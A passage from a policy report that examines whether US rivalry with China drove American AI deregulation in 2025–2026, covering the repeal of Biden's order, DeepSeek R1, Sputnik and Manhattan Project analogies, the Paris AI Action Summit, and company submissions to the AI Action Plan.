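The timing rules out R1 and the market reaction as drivers of the repeal, but not an older worry about China. In the summer of 2024, the Washington Examiner reported that critics of Biden's order were already saying it put American dominance over rivals like China at risk. That July, according to The Washington Post (2024), some of Trump's allies were drafting an order with a section called "Make America First in AI", which combined new military projects with an immediate review of "burdensome regulations". The people who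 advised Trump to repeal Biden's order may well have been thinking about China. But he had promised voters the repeal on other grounds, and his party was committed to undoing much of what Biden had done, so he would probably have kept the promise even if nobody had mentioned China.

DeepSeek could still have influenced what the administration did next, because the advisers who were to review Biden's policies and write the action plan did most of their work after 27 January. Anyone in the White House who had wanted to replace the reporting rules with lighter ones would have found it harder to argue for that in the week of the sell-off. The repeal was also selective. *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) reported that Trump kept Biden's recent order offering federal land for AI data centres, and CounselStack records that he replaced it only in July 2025. Keeping the order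 is consistent with an administration that cared about building capacity as well as undoing Biden's policies, and Trump made that choice before the sell-off.

### Was Sacks right that R1 vindicated the repeal?

The dates don't refute Sacks, because he claimed only that R1 had proved the repeal right, not that R1 had prompted it. But to support his claim, he would have needed to show that Biden's order had slowed American companies in the kind of work at which DeepSeek had succeeded.

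An American company that had done what DeepSeek did would have had nothing to report about the model under Biden's rules, because the reporting duty began at 10²⁶ operations of training computation. A common way to estimate that computation is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters active at each step and by the number of tokens in the training data. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The further training that produced R1 added little. The cluster of 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 was also far too small for the separate reporting duty on owners of large clusters.

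The order required companies above the threshold to file reports but allowed them to release their models. In his post, Sacks named no American model that the order had delayed. In July, the administration complained more mildly in its AI Action Plan that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). That worry is reasonable, because companies plan years ahead and reporting duties sometimes turn into licences, but the foreshadowed regime had not yet hamstrung anyone.

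Sacks's aside about China is also too simple. Meyer (2025) objected in Fortune at the time that China does have AI rules. The security assessments that held back Baidu's chatbot are one example. Sacks could answer that these rules mainly cover political content and that Beijing was not asking developers for the safety reports Biden wanted, but Chinese developers still had to deal with regulators too.

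R1 was a better test of two other policies: export controls and the use of computing thresholds to decide which models need oversight. DeepSeek had built the model with chips designed to comply with the controls. Opponents of the controls concluded that they had failed, and had perhaps led Chinese engineers to make do with less computing power. Supporters like Wang and Amodei concluded that Washington should close the gaps in them. As for thresholds, DeepSeek said R1 was on par with o1, yet the model had needed only a small fraction of the computation that triggered Biden's reporting duties. Regulators who look only at computation will therefore miss some capable models. Governor Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047 four months earlier. This problem calls for a better threshold, but would have been a poor reason to stop asking the largest developers for reports.

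Sacks made the same argument in a post in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interprets his post as a reply to that proposal, but adds that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's release of open weights. Kimi K3 is evidence about Chinese developers, and showing that a rule burdens companies would require evidence from the companies that obey it.

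### Sputnik

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 frightened Americans, partly because a rocket that could launch a satellite could probably also carry a nuclear warhead across the world. Congress and President Eisenhower responded in 1958 by creating NASA and the agency now called DARPA, which funds risky military research. They also enacted the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

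Andreessen's comparison describes the mood fairly well. Many Americans had assumed that their companies were far ahead, and a cheap and free Chinese product challenged that assumption in a way that years of reports about Chinese plans had not. A shock like this can be useful if it gets a government to do something worthwhile it had been putting off.

The Sputnik comparison works less well as a description of the event. Soviet engineers had done something no American had yet done, while R1 roughly matched a model OpenAI had already released, so Sacks could still speak of an American lead. The Soviet state also built its rockets in secret, whereas DeepSeek, a private company, published R1's weights and much of its method. Americans therefore gained some of the benefit directly, as Trump noticed. The Internet Governance Project adds that R1 did not surprise people who followed the field.

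The Sputnik comparison is weakest as an argument for lighter regulation. America responded to Sputnik with public money, new agencies and better schools, and exempting rocket makers from safety rules was not anyone's main proposal. The Trump administration nevertheless used the precedent in its AI Action Plan. In the copy reproduced by Chiang, the plan opens by saying that America must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". NASA, which won that race, received more than 4% of the federal budget at its peak in 1966. In May 2025 the administration had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half.

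A supporter of deregulation can defend the analogy. In 1957 the government was the main customer for rockets and paid for most of the research, so mobilising the country meant spending public money. In 2025 private companies had the best AI researchers and planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars of their own, so the equivalent step might be to remove whatever held them up. This argument is sensible for power lines and building permits, but applying it to safety rules assumes that those rules were among the main things holding companies back, and the comparison with Sputnik isn't evidence of that.

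After Sputnik, politicians including John F. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that America was ahead. Money spent in response to an exaggerated threat may still pay for good schools and laboratories, while abandoning a safety rule for the same reason adds risk and brings less benefit.

### The Manhattan Project

The other common comparison, to the Manhattan Project, is older than R1. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Transformer, retelling the story from the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

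In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, made such a project the leading proposal of its annual report. It suggested funded multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. That rating system rests on the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over private companies and which Biden had used to demand safety reports from the same industry.

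The original Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for deregulation because the government controlled it tightly. From 1942 the US Army ran it in secret, spent around $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, many of whom did not know what they were making. Its scientists checked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere before they tested one. In 1946 Congress placed nearly the whole field of atomic energy under a government monopoly. If AI followed this precedent, the state would control who works on the most powerful models, where the weights are kept and what researchers may publish.

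Some people want a single national project to build AGI, and they see the Manhattan Project as a model for control as much as for speed. They argue that if AGI would give its owner overwhelming power, it should not be built by a few companies with ordinary office security. A national project could guard the model weights properly and pool scarce chips. It could also stop for a safety problem without losing ground to an American competitor, which no private lab can do alone.

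In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Two of the three had warned about China for years, and Wang had bought his advertisement about the "AI War" only six weeks earlier. Their paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", argued that such a project would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. The project's data centres would be too large to hide, and Chinese leaders who saw them would expect America either to gain lasting power over China or to lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They would have a strong motive to prevent both outcomes, beginning with cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on the data centres.

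"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that mutual threats of sabotage could keep the peace, which it called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It said America should deter rivals from rushing to build superintelligence by being ready to sabotage their projects, and should accept that rivals could do the same. America should also keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and compete by making more of its own chips. The paper accepted the idea of an economic and military race but rejected a race to superintelligence.

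Their alternative depends on each side being able to tell how close the other is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they can: AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same data centre and disagree about whether it was time to act. The paper treats this uncertainty as a reason not to race at all. It argues that a race to AGI carries three dangers: the rival might win, fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war, and humanity might lose control of what the winner builds. The comparison with an arms race covers only the first two.

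They also write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Manhattan Project's scientists began work out of fear of a German bomb, and the project carried on after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. A programme built to beat a rival can likewise continue after evidence shows that the rival isn't competing, and an American AGI project could also persuade Beijing to start its own. Supporters can reply that in 1942 nobody knew how far Germany was from a bomb, and that waiting for certainty would have been reckless. That is a fair reason to start such a programme, but it doesn't justify ignoring new evidence once the work is under way.

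### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project and placed in a race for "global technology dominance". The order instructs the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories descend from the wartime project, to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers are to use it to train scientific models and build AI agents to test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 problems in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

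The comparison fits the institutions and the style of work, since the government would again direct national laboratories towards a set of hard technical goals. The mission differs in most other respects. The order does not aim at AGI, it depends on whatever money Congress provides, and secrecy is not the rule. Jin and colleagues mention a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which reflects the department's interest in models with public weights as tools for science. DeepSeek had become famous for releasing such models.

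Of the 2025 policies that came with a Sputnik or Manhattan Project analogy, the Genesis Mission was probably the closest to its historical model, and it did not require Washington to relax any rules on AI developers. The order creating it even set security requirements for outside partners who wanted access to the platform. Less than three weeks later, Trump signed his order against state AI laws. He evidently saw no conflict between a public programme and deregulation, but neither Sputnik nor the Manhattan Project is a precedent for deregulation.

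## Did rivalry with China turn the Paris summit against regulation?

Three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, politicians, company heads and researchers from more than 100 countries met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. On the second day, 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told them he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's declaration. According to CyberScoop's *Paris AI Summit*, the Trump administration had made clear that "innovation and competition with China" mattered more to it than safety. Vance plainly put innovation first in his speech, but it is harder to establish how much rivalry with China influenced the summit, partly because the French hosts had begun to move it away from safety months before he arrived.

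### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He kept it small, with 100 people from 30 countries, and it focused on the harm that the most capable models might do. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*, and both the United States and China were among them. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised that before the next one, in France, they would publish their plans for handling severe risks.

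The French organisers changed the summit's name and widened its subject. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* quotes two reasons that Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy on AI, gave in a podcast interview. She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which keeps people from being "on the front foot", and that after two summits the organisers wanted to show they were "not just meeting to meet". They chose five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

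DeepSeek could not have prompted this, because it released R1 when nearly all the preparatory work for the summit was over. More than 800 people had been meeting in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. Singh and Verdier, who chaired the working group on governance, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it met for seven months and included 29 states and seven technology companies. An older worry about China could still have influenced the French, and their motives are better evidence of that than the timing.

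### What Vance said

Vance spoke for about fifteen and a half minutes, and his speech runs to 2,364 words in Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). Counting the words he devoted to each target gives only approximate shares, because some sentences address two targets.

About 11% of Vance's speech was about European regulation of American companies. He said that the administration had heard reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He said the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, made companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. Neither law is about AI safety, and he never named the AI Act.

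"Ideological bias" and censorship took up another 8% or so. Vance recalled image generators that showed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, and promised that AI systems built in America would be free of such bias. His complaint about misinformation rules could also count here, which would make this share larger and the European one smaller.

Vance spent about 5% of his speech on large companies that ask for regulation. When a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He didn't name anyone, but Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate less than two years before. This is a serious argument against some safety rules, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. The argument doesn't depend on rivalry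 with China.

Vance spent about 10% of his speech, or a little over a minute and a half, on authoritarian regimes. He said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and that some regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. He also warned the audience against buying cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

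Vance used about 15% of his words to tell American workers that AI would make them more productive and would not replace them, which was more than he spent on any of these. Most of the rest of the speech dealt with energy, chips and the general promise of AI.

Vance did not say "China", but almost everyone in the hall must have known whom he meant. The Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting yards away, according to a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Worldcrunch took the passage as a reply to Macron, who had said the day before that he wanted to work on AI with everyone, including China. Vance ended it with the adage that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". He may well have been thinking of DeepSeek too, whose free chatbot had topped Apple's App Store two weeks earlier.

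A word count cannot show how much a theme mattered, because a speaker can put his main point in one sentence. The harms Vance attributed to regulation are better evidence. He said that too much of it could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that a new industrial revolution would never happen if rules scared innovators away from taking risks. He did not say that China would win as a result. His passage on authoritarian regimes instead supports export controls, security against theft and a refusal to buy Chinese equipment, all of which restrict business.

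Vance's speech still framed AI as a race. He called America the leader in AI and said that the administration planned "to keep it that way". His most quoted line was that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". China was the obvious rival, and a listener who already believed that safety rules help China could easily read that argument into the line. But when Vance said how the future would be won, he talked about power plants and chip factories.

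*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that liked the speech, describes it as a rejection of "European-style" precautionary regulation. That describes the speech's main target well. The first of Vance's four points was that America should be the "partner of choice" for other countries as they adopt AI. He treated European rules, which made American products harder to sell, and cheap Chinese products, which competed with them, as separate obstacles to that commercial aim.

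### The declaration and the American refusal

The summit's declaration was called the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, as did France, India, Japan, Australia and Canada. Press counts differ by a few, perhaps because the organisers kept the list open after the summit closed.

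The statement did not legally require its signatories to regulate anything. Its six priorities include narrowing the digital divide, avoiding market concentration, making AI sustainable, and keeping it "safe, secure and trustworthy". The practical measures are a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. In the paragraph on safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary promises made there, but add no new ones about frontier models. The refusals to sign therefore did not defeat any AI safety regulation, because the text contained none. But at Paris, governments did lose a forum that had focused mainly on the dangers of the most capable models.

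Vance's speech did not weaken the text either. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU delegations had a copy on 7 February, four days before he spoke. American diplomats could have pressed for changes before that.

Washington gave no official reasons for refusing, the Law Gazette reported. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *France's AI Action Summit* that the Americans reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. All of these are in the text, which mentions gender equality and several UN processes. The reported objections also fit Trump's other decisions. By then he had announced that America would leave the Paris climate agreement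 and the World Health Organization, and had ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programmes.

China signed the summit's statement and America did not, but none of the reported objections mentions China's signature. America had signed alongside China at Bletchley, though that was under Biden, so it proves little about whether Trump would. Zhang told the summit that China wanted to work with others on AI security, according to PYMNTS. Caroli adds that China announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute. A government gives up little by signing a text without obligations, so none of this shows that Chinese developers would accept the same limits as American ones. But American opponents of regulation could not cite Paris as a case of China refusing to cooperate.

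### London's reasons

The British refusal surprised people more, since Britain had started the summit series. A government spokesperson said that the UK agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security". Officials told the BBC that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street said "this isn't about the US", and the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position".

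By its own account, Britain wanted a text that said more about security. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that Britain's refusal to sign can be interpreted as a defence of the Bletchley legacy. That would make the refusal close to the opposite of Vance's position.

The British government was vague about what it had wanted to change in the statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what ministers disagreed with. In a written answer of 7 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said that Britain had worked hard on the wording but could not agree to all of it. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which words the government had wanted removed. The science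 minister, Lord Vallance, promised to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). When another peer asked about the refusal in July, Twycross (2025), replying for the government, repeated the two reasons from February almost word for word. She also wrote that ministers still intended to introduce AI legislation.

Others suspected that Britain was following America. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributes the refusal partly to "a strategic alignment with the US". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Both explanations can be true, since a government with real but modest complaints about a text might normally sign anyway, but refuse when signing would also annoy an ally.

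### What France wanted

Macron used the summit to present France as a place to build AI. He announced promises of more than €109 billion in investment over the following years. He said French nuclear power could run the data centres, and turned Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" into "plug, baby, plug". The organisers hoped to make Europe "a credible contender in an industry shaped by U.S.-China competition", according to *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, an Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told delegates that global leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". She announced a plan to add €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged.

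Macron's version of the race argument adds Europe as a third competitor, but he would have worried about Europe falling behind even if only the United States had been ahead. He was also courting investors as the summit's host, which gave him another reason to talk less about the dangers of AI.

French doubts about AI rules predated the summit by more than a year. In 2023 three researchers founded Mistral, a Paris company that trains general-purpose models, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, became an adviser and shareholder. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties for such models out of the EU AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead, but they failed. After negotiators agreed on the Act in December, Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it no longer invented. He said the British would have no such rules, and that Europe was far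 behind both the Chinese and the Americans.

Macron cited China in arguing against a rule fourteen months before the summit, but only as one of two countries that Europe had to catch up with. Mistral's main competitors for European customers were American. Just before the summit, Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot rather than OpenAI's ChatGPT.

In Paris, Macron promised to simplify regulation. His model was the restoration of Notre-Dame, which France had rebuilt in five years after the 2019 fire with the help of a special law that loosened the usual procedures. In his closing address he again favoured cutting red tape, but he also defended regulation as necessary for trustworthy AI, DW reported. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said. Vance had left by then. Macron wanted lighter rules that would still protect creators and children, which was much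 less deregulation than Vance was asking for.

American trade pressure gave Europeans another reason to relax regulation. Trump had just decided on steel and aluminium tariffs that would hit both Britain and the EU, and Vance's warning about American technology firms added to the pressure. A government that fears for its exports may soften its digital rules for reasons unrelated to China. The pressure came too late to explain the French agenda or the text of the declaration. It could have influenced Britain, which the BBC understood would not retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with Trump. It may also have influenced ministers and the Commission after the summit. Days later, Britain dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute, and the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI.

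### Disappointment and relief

The summit dismayed many people who worked on the risks of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted democracies to stay ahead of China, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Plenty of safety work took place in Paris outside the main hall. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, had led more than a hundred contributors in writing the first International AI Safety Report, published a week earlier, and he presented it at a series of side events. Caroli writes that many of the companies that had made promises in Seoul had kept them by publishing their frameworks. None of them presented a framework at the summit itself, where they used the stage to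 show new products.

Those who welcomed the change wanted different things. The R Street Institute was pleased to hear an American leader speak in favor of innovation without prior permission. The Oxford institute welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats because the declaration dealt with human rights, sustainability and the future of work, but it complained that the summit had done too little for global governance. Some who were glad to see the Bletchley agenda go therefore wanted more regulation than Bletchley had offered, aimed at other harms.

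### China's part in the outcome

Rivalry with China probably did not drive the French decision to move the summit away from safety. Macron wanted investment, he had a French company to promote, and he had already lost one argument over the AI Act. The American lead would have given him all of these motives even without China. R1 may have made European leaders more hopeful that a newcomer could catch up without the largest budget, but that was mostly a reason to invest.

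Rivalry with China explains the American refusal even less. The objections that reached the press were about multilateralism, diversity and the environment, and the same administration was leaving agreements on climate and health in which no AI race was at stake. Arguably, Washington avoids international agreements on AI so that it can compete with Beijing without constraints, and some officials may well think that way, but the administration would very likely have refused this text anyway. In his speech, Vance treated China more as a reason to guard technology and buy American than as a reason to drop safety rules, so the rivalry remained a mostly implicit justification for deregulation.

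In Britain's case, it is unclear whether rivalry with China influenced the decision. National security was one of the government's two stated reasons, and that could include China, but its complaint was that the declaration did too little about security, which is not an argument against rules. If China did influence the decision, it was more likely because Britain did not want to fall out with the United States, which was preoccupied with staying ahead of China. The wording that Kramer asked about would be better evidence on this than anything Downing Street told reporters in February.

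## What did companies ask for to beat China, and what did the AI Action Plan adopt?

On 6 February, five days before Vance spoke in Paris, the US government asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan, the strategy Trump had ordered in January. The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). People had until 15 March to submit up to 15 pages on almost any AI topic, including risks and technical safety standards.

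Officials had already decided the plan's purpose. They wrote in the notice that it would set out actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. They also stated as fact that Biden's order had held back private innovation. Companies hoping to persuade these officials had good reason to present their requests as ways to keep America ahead, so how often a company mentioned China in March is weak evidence of how much China worried it.

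*Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*, from the law firm Mintz, gave an early count. When the White House (2025) published the comments in April, it put the total above 10,000. The final figure is 10,068, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* from NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments and removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. The total is a poor measure of the balance of opinion, because more than 400 Hollywood figures signed a single comment, and a comment from OpenAI counted the same as one from a private citizen.

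### OpenAI's submission

OpenAI sent in its 15-page submission on 13 March. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, made proposals on state laws, exports, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, and linked all five to China.

He began with four advantages he thought China had. As an authoritarian state, it could quickly direct data, energy, talent and money to AI. It could also push other countries to adopt Chinese systems through the Belt and Road programme, which builds infrastructure abroad. America and its allies were creating the other two themselves, through what he called "regulatory arbitrage" and "copyright arbitrage".

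Arbitrage usually means profiting from a difference between two markets or sets of rules, as when a company moves its headquarters to a country with lower taxes. Lehane used the word for a difference in enforcement. American states were considering AI laws, some modelled on the EU's, that were "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies" (those based in the People's Republic of China). American developers would therefore bear the cost of complying, while Chinese developers would avoid it.

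This argument that safety rules slow American companies more than Chinese ones is better than the version most politicians offered, because it doesn't assume that China has no AI rules. A state attorney general can sue OpenAI more easily than a company in Hangzhou, and once that company has published a model's weights, no court can recall the copies. But the difference is smaller than it seems, because a state can apply its law to any company that does business there, as California would have done with SB 1047, and to an American firm that builds a product on Chinese weights. Lehane also didn't estimate how much any state law would cost OpenAI or delay its work. He wrote only that such laws "could" be burdensome and "may" hinder competitiveness.

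His remedy was for AI companies to work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single office in the Commerce Department. He suggested making this office a new version of the US AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that tested models by agreement with their developers. The office would coordinate standards for testing frontier models, check foreign models for back doors and give companies classified intelligence about threats. In return for taking part, companies would have an easier route to government contracts and would no longer have to obey state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September. He acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state rules would take an act of Congress.

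The companies would have given up little in this trade. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. Lehane proposed no penalty for a developer whose model did badly in a test, and no power to delay the model's release. In return, companies would have escaped the kind of state law that came closest to binding them. Federal testing makes sense because federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that no state has, but that isn't a reason to make the tests optional.

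Lehane complained about "781 and counting" state bills, but the preemption he described covered only rules on frontier model security, which very few of those bills contained. House Republicans proposed a much broader moratorium two months later.

### Copyright, exports and customers

Lehane used his strongest language about copyright. He wrote that if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies have no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is an American legal doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without permission, especially when the user makes something new from them. OpenAI held that training a model qualifies, and the New York Times was suing the company over this. Lehane wanted the government to weigh in on lawsuits where necessary and to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American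 firms.

He was comparing two extremes. Without fair use, companies could still buy licences, as OpenAI had already done from several publishers. The question is how much it would cost to license enough material, and how much worse a model would be if its developer could not afford it all. *America crafts an AI action plan*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose if it had to pay for data. The Hollywood signatories, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, replied that AI companies could negotiate licences like every other industry.

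Lehane argued more persuasively that Chinese developers would probably train on the same works whatever American courts decided. A strict rule would then handicap American laboratories without stopping the copying. But it would still make American companies pay creators, which is much of what creators were asking for. Copyright has little to do with AI safety, and OpenAI made its most extreme prediction about China while defending its position on copyright, over which it was being sued.

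On exports, the company wanted to change Biden's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Lehane proposed keeping the tiers but moving many more countries into the first, which would have no national cap. China and a few aligned countries would stay in the third tier, and he was open to controls on more kinds of chips. He described the total market as the whole world "less the PRC and its few allies", and counted each country that built on American systems as one China had not won. He also wanted first-tier countries to ban Huawei chips and some Chinese models.

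On infrastructure, he warned that hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP" if Washington moved slowly. He asked for tax credits, loans and guaranteed government purchases of computing. He also wanted faster approval for power lines, which can take ten years or more to complete, and special zones with quick permits for data centres and power plants, perhaps with a "national security waiver" from environmental review. The government would use the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to demand safety reports, to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers. One proposal would have bound AI companies by requiring them to give computing power to public universities.

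Finally, Lehane argued that American agencies should buy AI faster because China had "ambitious targets" for using it in its administration and armed forces. He said the federal security check for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, while a commercial check takes one to three. He wanted a quicker path with temporary waivers, and money for models trained on classified data. OpenAI was likely to make sales under both proposals.

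### What OpenAI wanted before R1

On the day it sent its submission, OpenAI (2025) announced that the proposals were "either derived from, or in the case of copyright represent updates to" its Economic Blueprint. The first edition of the Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), already contained most of the March demands. OpenAI published it on 13 January, a week before DeepSeek released R1.

Preemption appears in nearly the same form. Companies would have a "defined, voluntary pathway" to test models with the government, and in return would be exempt from state rules on the risks that federal security agencies handled. OpenAI argued from the history of the car, saying that the British industry stagnated under the Red Flag Act of 1865, which made someone walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag, while in America the federal government cleared the way. Axios reported the demand the same day in *OpenAI's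 new "blueprint"* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected within the week, in *Star-Spangled AI*, that OpenAI "concedes very little" in exchange for total preemption of state safety rules.

DeepSeek therefore cannot have prompted the request, but OpenAI's stated reason for it changed. In January OpenAI complained that a patchwork of state and foreign rules might hinder "American competitiveness". It did not use the phrase "regulatory arbitrage", and it did not mention China when it discussed state laws. By March it counted those laws among China's strategic advantages.

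Its case on copyright changed in a similar way. The Blueprint asked that AI be able to learn from publicly available information "just like humans do", and complained that developers in unnamed countries ignored intellectual property owners. The March version added a prediction that America would lose the race, and cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was not secure.

OpenAI was already using China to argue for infrastructure in January, when its Blueprint said that $175 billion in global funds would flow to Chinese-backed projects if America did not attract it. The Blueprint proposed the special zones, the new power lines and the computing for universities, and OpenAI added the priority for turbines and the environmental waiver later. The Blueprint also recommended sharing frontier models with allies and keeping them from adversaries, but it could hardly have included the detailed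 tiers, because the diffusion rule appeared in the Federal Register two days later. OpenAI expanded its proposal for faster government purchasing from a sentence in January to a whole chapter in March.

OpenAI had cited China from the start, mainly as a reason to build and export. After R1, it also cited China in the two areas where it wanted relief from the law. By this report's test, R1 was a justification for those requests. An older worry about China could still have contributed to them, since in July 2024 Altman had described a contest with authoritarian states.

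In January, OpenAI had praised the states as "laboratories for democracy", proposed that developers attach information about origin to AI-generated images and sound, and listed protections for children. The March submission left out all three. The 15-page limit and the intended readers may be part of the reason. The word "safety" occurs three times in the submission, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute.

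### The same race, different requests

Google submitted its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) on the same day. The company complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, and copyright and privacy rules that would leave public data open for training. Platformer also quotes Google's request that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse their models.

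Abiri cites Google's phrase "global AI competition" as an example of companies using the AI race to argue against regulation. Google did describe AI as a race, but it argued for preemption without mentioning China, writing that fragmented law would slow AI development.

Google did mention China in its proposals on patents. It said the number of American patents granted to Chinese entities had risen by over 30% in the latest year, and warned that foreign owners of wrongly granted patents could block American AI firms. It therefore wanted the patent office to stop using its discretion to refuse requests to re-examine patents. Google, Apple and others had sued the office over the same practice in 2020, before anyone connected it with an AI race.

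Meta mainly worried that the government might stop it from publishing the weights of its models. In its submission, which it gave to Platformer, Meta wrote that export controls on open models would take America "out of that race" and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. It also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Platformer notes that Meta and OpenAI both used DeepSeek to support policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek became famous, and that researchers had already used Meta's Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

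Anthropic used the race with China to ask for more government involvement. Anthropic (2025) expected that AI systems with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields could emerge as early as late 2026 or 2027. It asked OSTP to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop security tests for powerful models and hire people to run them. It also said developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed that they posed critical risks to national security. None of the other three companies asked for such a requirement.

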